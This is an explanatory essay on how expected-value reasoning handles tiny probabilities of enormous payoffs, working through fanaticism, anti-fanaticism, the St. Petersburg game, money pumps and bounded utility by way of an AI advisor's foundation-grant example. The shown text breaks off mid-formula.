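# How AI advisors should reason when tiny probabilities dominate expected value

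## Expected value, long shots and what an advisor has to decide

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Its most familiar rule is to maximize expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adding up the results, and taking the option with the highest total. The rule mostly gives sensible answers in ordinary choices, but it gives much stranger ones when an outcome's value is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else in the sum. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued over such cases for more than three centuries. AI models now face them when someone with money or a career to commit asks for strategic advice.

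### The foundation case

A charitable foundation asks an AI model which of two grants to make. One is a safe bet that is certain to save 2,000 lives. The other is a long shot with a one in a billion chance of saving ten trillion lives and no effect otherwise. The long shot's expected value is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹³ = 10,000 lives, five times that of the safe bet, but it has a 99.9999999 percent chance of saving nobody.

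*In Defense of Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022), starts with a similar choice. A donor has $2,000 to give. One charity would spend it on bednets and prevent one death from malaria. The other would spend it on speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. That research has a tiny chance of eventually allowing blissful minds to run on positronium forever. Even if the chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research would have the higher expected value. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2019 that one large bednet charity prevents a young child's death for about every $3,710, a figure Wilkinson cites. At that rate, the foundation's safe option of saving 2,000 lives would cost about $7.4 million.

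Ten trillion is more than a thousand times the number of people now alive, so a long shot of this size has to concern future generations. The obvious candidate would be a project to lower the risk of human extinction, and some estimates of those stakes are far higher. Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) quotes Nick Bostrom's figure of at least 10⁵² digital human lives for a future interstellar civilization. With stakes that large, an expected value maximizer would pass up enormous amounts of good for a change in probability of around 10⁻³⁰.

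That is the small-chance version of the case. In the small-shift version, the same 10¹³ lives already have a 50 percent chance of being saved. The foundation can save 2,000 other people whatever happens to the 10¹³, or raise the chance for the 10¹³ from 50 percent to 50.0000001 percent. In the small-danger version, the world faces a 1 in 10⁹ chance of losing 10¹³ lives. The foundation can remove that danger, but 2,000 people will die as a result, say because it closes a health programme to pay for the work.

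| Version | Certain option | Option that rests on a tiny probability | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance | 2,000 saved | 10¹³ saved with chance 10⁻⁹ (expected: 10,000 saved) | The long shot |
| Small shift | 2,000 saved on top of whatever happens (expected total: 5 × 10¹² + 2,000) | Chance of saving 10¹³ goes up by 10⁻⁹ (expected total: 5 × 10¹² + 10,000) | The long shot |
| Small danger | Pay, and lose 2,000 | Do not pay, and lose 10¹³ with chance 10⁻⁹ (expected: 10,000 lost) | Paying |

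The options differ by 8,000 expected lives in every row. But in the small-danger version, expected value favours the certain option, and anyone who keeps the 2,000 lives is gambling that the disaster will not come.

### A game with an infinite expected value

Each option in the table is a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If a prospect has outcomes with values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. Improbable outcomes can dominate this total, as a simple coin game shows.

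The St. Petersburg game has one player and a fair coin. Someone flips the coin until it first lands heads, and the player then receives $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, on the third $8, and so on. The probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the expected payoff is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite price for one turn. Yet the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* repeats Ian Hacking's guess that few of us would pay even $25. A player who paid that much would lose money fifteen times out of sixteen.

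Every flip adds one dollar of expected value, so the first thirty flips account for only $30 of the infinite total. The rest comes from runs in which the first thirty flips are all tails, which have a probability of just under 1 in 10⁹. The foundation's long shot depends on a similarly small probability.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, with a die in place of the coin. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, credits the mathematician Gabriel Cramér with restating it in terms of a coin, in a letter of 1728, and with proposing the reply that shaped the later theory. Cramér wrote that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If the worth of a sum to its owner grows only as its square root, Cramér's version of the game, which starts at one coin instead of two, is worth about 2.9 coins. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli independently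 proposed a logarithm instead of a square root. Both proposals give the game a finite value when it pays in money, but they fail if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the player's declining interest in them. The modern version pays 2ⁿ units of whatever the player cares about.

### Value and utility

Cramér's square root is an early utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that an agent prefers the prospect with the higher average. If u is the utility function, the expected utility of a prospect is p₁u(v₁) + p₂u(v₂) + … + pₙu(vₙ). The formula looks almost the same as the one for expected value, and introductory writing often conflates the two, but the difference matters a great deal here.

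In the foundation case, value is the number of lives saved. An agent is risk-neutral about lives if it ranks prospects by the expected number saved, and risk-averse if it would rather save that expected number for certain than take the gamble. Some risk aversion about money is sensible. Anyone who is not already very rich should prefer a sure $1 million to a 1 percent chance of $101 million, because the hundredth million does less for them than the first. But the two-thousandth person saved gains as much as the first, so it is natural to think that saving twice as many people is twice as good.

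One might expect expected utility theory to turn that thought into a requirement of risk neutrality, but it does not. The usual argument for the theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, rests on four axioms. In the versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out, they are roughly these:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two prospects.
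- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: for any prospect that lies between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same extra prospect into both sides of a comparison leaves the ranking as it was.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is some utility function whose expected value the agent maximizes. The theorem doesn't specify the shape of that function. Tarsney points out in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that even if the value of saving n lives rises in strict proportion to n, the axioms do not imply that anyone should maximize the expected number of lives saved. Some decision theorists accept this and leave it to ethics to settle what attitudes to take toward risk when lives are at stake. The foundation therefore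 can't identify the right grant by testing whether its preferences are consistent.

Suppose the AI model applies Cramér's square root to lives. The safe bet then has an expected utility of √2,000, or about 44.7, and the long shot has 10⁻⁹ × √10¹³, or about 0.003. The model recommends the safe bet without breaking any of the axioms. But it also treats a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion lives as equal to a 1 in 316 chance of saving one person, which many people would find as hard to accept as choosing the long shot.

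The square root doesn't get rid of long shots altogether, either. If the probability stays at 1 in 10⁹, the long shot has the higher expected utility again once the payoff passes 2 × 10²¹ lives. A utility function that bends more sharply would raise that threshold, but within expected utility theory, only a ceiling on utility removes it.

### Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" as a technical term for the willingness to take such bets without limit. It describes a pattern of preferences rather than a temperament. Tarsney states fanaticism and its opposite as claims about what rationality requires. Let G be some outcome and B a worse one.

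- Fanaticism about gains: for every such pair, and every probability p above zero, there is an outcome so good that an agent must prefer a chance p of it, with B otherwise, to G for certain.
- Fanaticism about losses: for every such pair, and every p above zero, there is an outcome so bad that an agent must prefer B for certain to a chance p of it, with G otherwise.
- Anti-fanaticism about gains: for some such pair, and some p above zero, an agent must prefer G for certain to a chance p of any outcome whatever, with B otherwise.
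- Anti-fanaticism about losses: for some such pair, and some p above zero, an agent must prefer a chance p of any outcome whatever, with G otherwise, to B for certain.

The two fanatical theses also require the preference to hold for every probability larger than p, and the two anti-fanatical theses also require it to hold for every probability smaller than p.

Wilkinson defines fanaticism in terms of which prospect is better, while Tarsney speaks of what an agent must prefer. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same idea "recklessness". They note that it has a counterpart for suffering, in which someone who is reckless about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more years of it.

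If value has no upper limit, maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism about gains. The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with a series of charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, Charity C has a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000, and so on to Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. Every charity after A saves ten lives in expectation, so an expected value maximizer who prefers B to A must also prefer Z to A. Most people stop preferring the long shot to A at some point in the series. Tarsney strengthens the intuition with a personal choice between a hundred good years for certain and a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life, with instant death otherwise. Hardly anyone would take the gamble, however good the better life might be.

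The foundation case is a weaker test of fanaticism than it first appears, because of the words "every" and "some" in these definitions. A fanatic is committed to there being some number of lives that would justify a 1 in 10⁹ chance, but that number need not be 10¹³. The model with the square root rejects this long shot but is still a fanatic, since it would accept the same chance of a payoff above 2 × 10²¹. An anti-fanatic might accept the foundation's long shot but reject a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance, however large the payoff. To tell the two apart, one would have to hold the probability fixed and keep raising the stakes.

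Risk aversion and anti-fanaticism are also easy to confuse, because both can favour the safe bet in the small-chance version. They recommend different choices in the small-danger version. A risk-averse agent has even more reason than a risk-neutral one to sacrifice 2,000 lives to remove the danger. An anti-fanatic about losses, if 1 in 10⁹ falls below its threshold, refuses to sacrifice the 2,000 lives and leaves the danger in place.

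A permissive view between the two theses holds that rationality requires neither pattern. It might allow an agent to have either, or to have no settled preference between some safe bets and some long shots. An argument against fanaticism is therefore not enough to establish anti-fanaticism. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends a permissive view that allows a range of attitudes and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of each extreme.

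### A small probability and a small difference in probability

All four definitions compare a certainty with a tiny chance, but real decisions seldom look like that. Tarsney illustrates the difference with two decision tables. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure gain of 1 and a 2ε probability of gaining 1/ε, where ε is a very small number. In the second, the agent already has a probability of 0.5 − ε of gaining 1/ε, and can either improve every outcome by 1 or raise that probability by 2ε. In both tables, pursuing the larger gain has an expected value exactly 1 unit higher. In the second table, however, no outcome is improbable, and only the difference between the two probabilities of gaining 1/ε is small.

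In the foundation's small-shift version, likewise, the safe bet saves either 10¹³ + 2,000 people or just 2,000, with a 50 percent chance of each. The long shot has a 50.0000001 percent chance of saving 10¹³ people and a 49.9999999 percent chance of saving nobody. A rule of ignoring any outcome less likely than one in a million would remove the long shot's whole payoff in the small-chance version, but it would have no effect in the small-shift version, where every outcome has a probability of about 50 percent.

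This kind of choice is much more common. A candidate has some middling chance of winning without a given person's vote, and the vote raises that chance slightly. Work on extinction risk is similar, since humanity might survive without a given grant and might not survive with it. Tarsney thinks that anyone unwilling to take the gamble in the simple table will be unwilling to take it in the other one too. If so, anti-fanaticism has to cover small shifts in probability as well as small chances: a large enough improvement to every outcome must always be better than a small enough shift of probability from one outcome to another, however much the two outcomes differ in value. This thesis is much stronger than the one about certainties, and so harder to defend.

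One could argue that the two versions are equivalent if we count only the difference the foundation makes. The small-shift version then also offers a 1 in 10⁹ chance of making a difference of 10¹³ lives, and otherwise no difference. Tarsney objects that an agent ought ultimately to care about how well things actually turn out. This objection is persuasive for a foundation that wants the world to go well. It is less persuasive for a donor who wants to have helped somebody, and an advisor may not know which of the two it is talking to.

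### An advisor's position

So far, the agent who weighs the prospects could also be the one who bears the consequences of the decision. But an AI advisor recommends a choice to someone else. The foundation's trustees, its donors and the people it hopes to help may have attitudes to risk that differ from one another's and from whatever attitude the model acquired in training.

The model also advises many people, so if it recommends long shots as a policy, it places many bets where a director who backs one long shot places only one. If a million foundations each took an independent gamble like the one above, together they would give up two billion lives they could have saved for certain, and the chance that even one gamble paid off would be about 0.1 percent. With a billion such gambles, the chance of at least one success rises to 63 percent. The odds are worse if all the gambles depend on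 the same assumption, such as one theory about the far future, because they would then all fail together, and adding more gambles wouldn't raise the chance of a success.

The 1 in 10⁹ is stipulated in the foundation case, but in practice a user types it in or the model estimates it, and there is very little experience to check it against. Expected value rises in proportion to the stated payoff, so a user who wants a particular recommendation can get it from a naive expected value maximizer by adding zeros. Changing 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ multiplies the long shot's expected value by a thousand. Philosophers call the extreme form of this trick Pascal's mugging. An advisor facing a long shot therefore has to decide whether to believe the 1 in 10⁹, and how much a genuine 1 in 10⁹ should count.

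## Arguments for and against following long shots

Suppose the AI model has looked into the foundation's long shot and accepts the probability of 1 in 10⁹. Most people would still want it to recommend saving the 2,000. Wilkinson thinks this reaction deserves little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly even when the stakes are ordinary. In one study that Wilkinson cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that resistance to fanaticism grows stronger the more one thinks about it.

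The studies suggest that the threshold below which people ignore probabilities is far too high. But someone who is wrong to ignore a 1 in 100 chance could still be right to ignore a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. Most of the debate is therefore about general principles and which of them each side would have to give up.

### A series of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only with probability 0.999. That looks like a good trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

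Two premises lead to this result. The first is that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. The second is transitivity, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. The exact numbers don't matter, because finitely many slight drops can take a probability from 1 to any level above zero. If some larger prize makes up for each drop, then by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first.

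So every theory of how to value prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, meaning roughly fanatical.
- It is timid. For some prize and some pair of probabilities that are very close together, no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than the original prize at the higher one. This has to be true however strictly one defines "very close".
- It is non-transitive.

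The same trilemma arises for suffering. Someone who is timid about losses will sometimes refuse a deal that would greatly reduce the amount of suffering they risk, because it would make suffering slightly more likely.

The argument from these trades supports the claim that some prize would justify a 1 in 10⁹ chance, but it doesn't establish that the foundation's prize of 10¹³ lives would be enough. It takes about 20,700 cuts of 0.1 percent to reduce a certainty to a 1 in 10⁹ chance. If each cut came with a tenfold increase in lives, starting from 2,000, the final prize would be a number with more than 20,000 digits. To reach only 10¹³ lives in the same number of steps, each trade would offer about 0.108 percent more lives in return for a 0.1 percent lower chance, and turning that down looks like ordinary caution.

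Critics of fanaticism mostly reject the first premise, and Wilkinson grants that some readers will think this a minor concession. The obvious objection is that they must then name the trade at which the devil's offers stop being good, and any choice looks arbitrary. Barrett responds by treating the line between negligible and non-negligible probabilities as vague. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Similarly, many cuts of a tenth of a percent can make a probability negligible even though no single cut seems to.

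This explains why each trade looks good while the whole series looks terrible, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop. An advisor that takes some but not all of the devil's trades will at some point accept one and refuse the next, with no better reason for stopping there than one step earlier.

Wilkinson poses a further dilemma for people who stop following long shots at some point. Suppose they hold that no prize at a 1 in 10⁹ chance is better than saving 2,000 people for certain. They may still accept that a big enough prize at those odds is better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying every payoff in that comparison by 2,000 then overturns their ranking, even though the choice has the same structure and each life counts the same. Otherwise, they must hold that no prize at 1 in 10⁹ is better than any sure gain, however trivial. Then somewhere between 1 in 10⁹ and certainty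 there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Bounded utility faces the first problem and a fixed cutoff for small probabilities faces the second, although a vague cutoff would at least make the jump less sharp.

### People nobody can affect

Average utilitarians want to raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. A standard objection is that, on this view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism face a similar objection, even if they think the value a life adds doesn't depend on who else exists.

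Barrett gives an example with five equally likely states of the world. The long shot produces 1,000 happy lives in one state and none in the others, while the safe bet produces one happy life in every state. A distant galaxy, which neither option affects, contains between zero and four happy lives.

| Happy lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
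| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe bet plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the galaxy included, the long shot is as likely as the safe bet to reach any total from one to five lives, and only the long shot can go higher, so it stochastically dominates the safe bet. Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a dominating prospect is better. A person who would take the safe bet if the galaxy were empty therefore has to switch to the long shot on learning of these distant lives.

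The argument also works with the foundation's numbers, where the long shot's chance of success is one in a billion rather than one in five. Suppose there are a billion equally likely states, and the long shot succeeds in one of them. A distant galaxy is empty in that state and holds 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 people and so on in the others, up to almost two trillion. If a happy life counts the same wherever it is, the long shot now dominates the safe bet. An expected value maximizer preferred the long shot all along, but anyone who preferred the safe bet has to change their mind because of strangers in another galaxy.

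Changing one's mind in this way violates separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to both options never changes which is better. Someone who accepts both separability and the dominance principle must prefer the long shot even when the galaxy is empty, and the same reasoning leads to fanaticism in general.

The example relies on a coincidence, because the galaxy is empty exactly when the long shot succeeds. Wilkinson's "Indology objection" doesn't need this coincidence. Historians know even less about life in the ancient Indus Valley than about ancient Egypt, so they are very uncertain how much welfare it contained. Wilkinson uses a theorem of Tarsney's to argue that uncertainty of the right kind can make a long shot dominate a safe bet, even if the uncertainty is unrelated to whether the long shot succeeds. An anti-fanatic who could spend years finding out what happened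 in the Indus Valley would conclude, whatever they discovered, that the long shot was no better than the safe bet. But until they do the research, they have to say the long shot is better. Wilkinson finds it more absurd to ignore a conclusion you know you would reach than to accept fanaticism.

### Each person's chances

In 2026, Tarsney gave another argument for fanaticism that starts from each individual's prospects. It adapts easily to the foundation's case. The ten trillion people whom the long shot might save can be divided into a billion groups of 10,000. A hypothetical third option is a lottery that picks one group at random and saves everyone in it. The lottery is certain to save 10,000 people, so it is better than a safe bet that saves 2,000.

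Each of the ten trillion people has a 1 in 10⁹ chance of survival under both the lottery and the long shot. If two prospects are equally good whenever they give every individual the same chances, then the long shot is as good as the lottery and therefore, like the lottery, better than the safe bet. Unlike the argument from the devil's trades, this one applies to the foundation's actual numbers.

Tarsney's own version adds happy people to the world instead of saving them, and it covers every probability above zero. It needs transitivity and three other premises:

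- Anteriority: prospects that give each possible person the same chances are equally good.
- Positive Additions: adding enough happy people to a worse outcome can always make it better than a given better one.
- Superdominance: a prospect is better if every one of its outcomes is better than every outcome of the alternative.

Tarsney thinks this is the most compelling argument for fanaticism but rejects it because of doubts about Anteriority. Suppose a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two spaceships. There are two equally likely theories of the universe. On the first, the universe is vast and almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations, while on the second, humanity is probably alone. The first ship will work only if the first theory is true, and the second ship only if the second theory is true. The choice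 of ship makes no difference to any individual's chances, but Tarsney still finds it reasonable to prefer the second ship, because building it makes intelligent life much more likely to survive somewhere.

A similar concern for how the world as a whole turns out would favour the lottery over the long shot, because the lottery is sure to save 10,000 people and the long shot will almost certainly save nobody.

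A defender of Anteriority might reply that none of the ten trillion people has a reason of their own to prefer the lottery. Anyone who sides with Tarsney has to accept that one option can be worse than another even though it gives nobody worse prospects.

### When the number of outcomes is infinite

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) uses three lotteries over happy lives to prove that Separability, at least, must have exceptions, although both it and Anteriority look like principles one could hold without any. The proof adapts earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane.

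Lottery W is a St. Petersburg game that pays out in happy lives. Lotteries X and Y use the same coin flips as W, plus one extra flip. If the extra flip lands heads, X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. Y does the same with heads and tails swapped.

| Happy lives | Extra coin heads; 1, 2, 3 … flips | Extra coin tails; 1, 2, 3 … flips |
|---|---|---|
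| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X here and Y far away | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |
| W here and W's result again far away | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

Taken alone, X has a ½ chance of one life, a ¼ chance of three, a ⅛ chance of seven, and so on. W has the same probabilities with one more life in each case, so W is better than X. For the same reason, W is better than Y. By separability, W here and W far away must then be better than X here and Y far away, but the last two rows of the table are identical.

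The Indology objection has a similar flaw. It assumes that if one option is no better than another given any possible answer to a question, then it is no better before the answer is known. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so the premises of Wilkinson's argument contradict one another. Tarsney finds the same problem with Anteriority. With infinitely many outcomes, two prospects can give each possible person exactly the same chances even though every outcome of the first is better than every outcome of the second.

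Fanatics can respond by limiting these principles to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The limited principles are enough for the cases of the galaxy with a billion possible populations and the lottery over groups, but not for the Indology objection, which uses an infinite range of possibilities. Russell confirms that the limited version of separability is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism.

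Their opponents object that there is no good reason for the limit. The reason for believing in separability was that distant people are irrelevant to a choice that can't affect them, and that reason doesn't depend on how many outcomes a prospect has. Barrett adds that everyone who accepts stochastic dominance and unlimited value must let distant events matter in some cases, so it is unfair to hold this against anti-fanatics alone.

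The limited principles still have some plausibility. By analogy, the order in which one adds a finite list of numbers never affects the total, and that rule is still reliable even though order does matter for some infinite series. Russell takes neither side and calls the situation "unstable", since sweeping versions of the principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions count in favour of it. One can also keep separability in full and avoid fanaticism by supposing that there is a limit to how much value a galaxy can contain, but it is strange to believe that further happy lives there couldn't make up for large losses elsewhere.

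### A game that is better than all its prizes

The strongest argument against fanaticism also uses infinitely many outcomes. An expected value maximizer prefers the St. Petersburg game, which has infinite expected value, to any prize the game could yield. Fanaticism is enough to create games of this kind, even without the rest of expected value theory.

Given a poor outcome B and a better outcome o₁, fanaticism about gains implies that there is an outcome o₂ so good that a ¼ chance of it, with B otherwise, is better than o₁ for certain. There is also an o₃ such that a ⅛ chance of it, with B otherwise, is better than o₂ for certain, and so on without end. In one possible game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins oₙ if that takes n flips. This game has a ¼ chance of o₂, and all its other prizes are better than B. So it is better than a ¼ chance of o₂ with B otherwise, which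 is better than o₁ for certain. By the same steps, the game is better than o₂, o₃ and every later prize.

Tarsney uses such games to build a money pump, a series of choices, each in line with an agent's preferences, that leaves the agent worse off than an available alternative. For someone who maximizes expected lives saved, prizes that double will do:

- Green saves 2, 4, 8, 16 … lives, depending on the flips of a green coin.
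- Low Blue saves 4, 8, 16, 32 … lives, depending on the flips of a blue coin.
- High Blue saves 8, 16, 32, 64 … lives, depending on the same blue coin.

The agent first chooses between Low Blue and High Blue. Low Blue is final. If the agent chooses High Blue, it sees how many lives the blue coin would save and can then trade that result for a turn at Green.

Suppose the agent chooses High Blue and the result is 64 lives. Green has an infinite expected value, so the agent gives up the 64 lives to play Green. It would do the same with any finite number of lives. If it can foresee this, it knows at the start that choosing High Blue will leave it with Green. Low Blue is better than Green, because it saves twice as many lives at every probability, so the agent chooses Low Blue. Yet if it had chosen High Blue and kept the result, it would have saved twice as many lives as with Low Blue, however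 the blue coin fell.

A fanatic could try to avoid the loss by planning to keep the High Blue result and sticking to the plan. Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan can bind an agent whose later preferences are perfectly rational. He thinks a better reply is that no agent can expect complete protection against such losses when there are infinitely many outcomes. If good arguments support fanatical preferences, then the loss comes from being in an unlucky situation and isn't a sign of irrationality.

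The money pump also disappears if the games have a limit. Suppose each game ends after at most thirty flips, and nobody is saved if all thirty land tails. Green is then worth 30 expected lives, so the agent keeps any High Blue result of 32 or more. It can choose High Blue at the start without undoing that choice later. The money pump is therefore a reason not to follow long shots without limit. The foundation could accept that and still back a 1 in 10⁹ chance of saving 10¹³ people.

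Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories are "infinity-obsessed", because they rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff. Barrett points out that nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. A consistent fanatic would therefore have to spend all their effort looking for slight differences in the odds of achieving it. This would be a serious problem for an advisor, since speculation about infinite goods could displace almost any request.

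### Why always taking the sure gain leads in a circle

The money pump is an argument for anti-fanaticism only if one also assumes completeness, the axiom that a rational agent can always rank any two prospects.

Anti-fanaticism also has a problem if it is extended to small shifts in probability, so that a large enough sure improvement always beats a small enough shift. Tarsney proves that this extended thesis conflicts with three very modest principles: that for every outcome there is a better one, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences are not circular.

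This example illustrates the idea with unrealistically large probabilities. Suppose an agent would always rather save 2,000 more people for certain than shift 25 percent of the probability from one outcome to another. The table lists how many people each prospect saves in each of four equally likely states.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
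| B | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| D | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| E | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

A and B can be seen as different improvements on a starting point that saves nobody in state 1 and 8,000 people in each of the other states. A raises the chance of saving 8,000 people from 75 to 100 percent, while B saves 2,000 more people in every state. This agent always takes the sure improvement, so it prefers B to A and, by the same reasoning, C to B, D to C and E to D. But E is the same prospect as A, so the agent's preferences form a cycle. In Tarsney's 2023 version, each step takes away slightly more, and the final prospect is worse than the first in every state.

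Repeatedly refusing long shots can lead to a worse outcome for certain, and a smaller probability only means that it takes more choices to get there. Suppose a foundation always prefers saving 2,000 people for certain to a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of saving 10 trillion, whatever that chance is to begin with. All 10 trillion start out safe in each of a billion equally likely states, and the foundation faces this choice once for each state. Each time, it saves 2,000 more people for certain and gives up the 10 trillion in one more state. After a billion choices, it has saved 2 trillion people in every state and lost 10 trillion. Real decisions won't line up this neatly, but a model that gave many clients the same advice could come closer to this than any single foundation would.

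The least objectionable response may be to accept circular preferences. Tarsney takes this option seriously because the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, which makes them very hard to exploit. One could also deny that better outcomes are always preferable. An agent might consider all outcomes equally desirable once they are at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives. Tarsney finds that implausible, and it would leave the agent indifferent between saving a trillion people and saving two trillion. Standard forms of bounded utility avoid the circle, but only because they sometimes rank a tiny shift in probability above a sure gain.

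### The room in between

Tarsney (2026) defends constrained permissivism, in which the money pump and the circle set the limits of rational preference. On this view, fanatical preferences are irrational, and so are preferences for sure improvements over every sufficiently small shift in probability. Between these limits, an agent may maximize the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value. One foundation could therefore rationally back the long shot because it counts lives in strict proportion up to 10¹⁰⁰, while another could rationally take the safe bet because its utility function flattens out after a few million lives.

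An agent may also have gaps in its preferences, though these carry a risk. Suppose the foundation has no preference between saving 2,000 people and the long shot, and none between the long shot and saving 1,999 people. It might give up saving 2,000 people for the long shot, then give up the long shot to save 1,999, and so save one fewer person for no reason. To prevent this, Tarsney proposes a rule against plans that are worse than some available alternative. Under this rule, once the foundation has turned down saving 2,000 people, it must not then accept saving 1,999. An AI advisor could follow the rule only if it knew what its client had already turned down, which is a problem if it has no memory of earlier conversations.

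The limits are tighter on anti-fanaticism than on fanaticism. A rational agent may rank any finite list of prospects exactly as an expected value maximizer would. But no rational agent can adopt every ranking that the strongest form of anti-fanaticism requires, because some of those rankings, like the one from A to E, are circular. Tarsney admits that the permissive position gives up Anteriority, allows people to take gambles that seem plainly foolish, and offers them little guidance about which attitude to adopt.

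Barrett wants to keep more of common sense, arguing that fanaticism is so implausible that only a very strong argument could justify it, and that the existing arguments either apply only to particular versions of moderation or cause just as much trouble for fanatics. The rule Barrett finds most attractive ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference, whatever would have happened anyway. It favours the safe bet in both the small-shift and small-chance versions of the foundation case, provided that 1 in 10⁹ is below its threshold. But if each new position counts as the status quo for the next choice, a foundation following the rule also accepts all billion trades, which together lose it eight trillion lives. Barrett answers the devil's trades by saying that the threshold is vague, but that doesn't help here, because the probability at every step can be well below any vague threshold.

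Barrett doesn't say where the threshold lies, but cites proposals ranging from 1 in 10,000, suggested by the Comte de Buffon in 1777, to 1 in two quadrillion, suggested by the philosopher Bradley Monton. The foundation's long shot is negligible by Buffon's standard but well worth considering by Monton's.

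## Capping how much an outcome can count (bounded utility)

Under Buffon's and Monton's thresholds, the foundation would disregard some probabilities. It could also turn down long shots by keeping every probability as it is and limiting how much any outcome can count. A bounded utility function does this by putting a ceiling on the utility of every outcome, however good. If the ceiling is 1 and saving nobody has a utility of 0, a one-in-a-billion chance of anything has an expected utility of at most 10⁻⁹. Any sure gain with a higher utility than that is better, no matter how many zeros a user adds to the long shot's payoff.

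### From Menger to the axioms

Cramér's and Daniel Bernoulli's answers to the St. Petersburg game fail if the prizes grow fast enough, an objection that Beckstead and Thomas trace back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. If utility is the square root of the prize, as Cramér proposed, prizes of 4ⁿ coins are enough to make the expected utility infinite. The objection applies to any utility function without an upper bound, because for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and a game that pays each of those prizes with probability 1/2ⁿ has infinite expected utility.

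Such games also conflict with the axioms of expected utility theory. One axiom, continuity, requires that some chance of playing the game, and otherwise saving nobody, be exactly as good as saving 2,000 people for certain. But any chance of playing, however small, has infinite expected utility and so is better than saving the 2,000, while a zero chance means saving nobody, which is worse. An unbounded utility function can satisfy the axioms only if prospects like this one are excluded, and *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that standard versions of the theory usually require bounded utilities.

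A ceiling also stops the money pump with the green and blue coins. The game's expected utility is then below the ceiling, so some of its prizes are better than the game, and an agent who wins one of them will keep it.

### The foundation's choice under a ceiling

A simple function with a ceiling is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/B),

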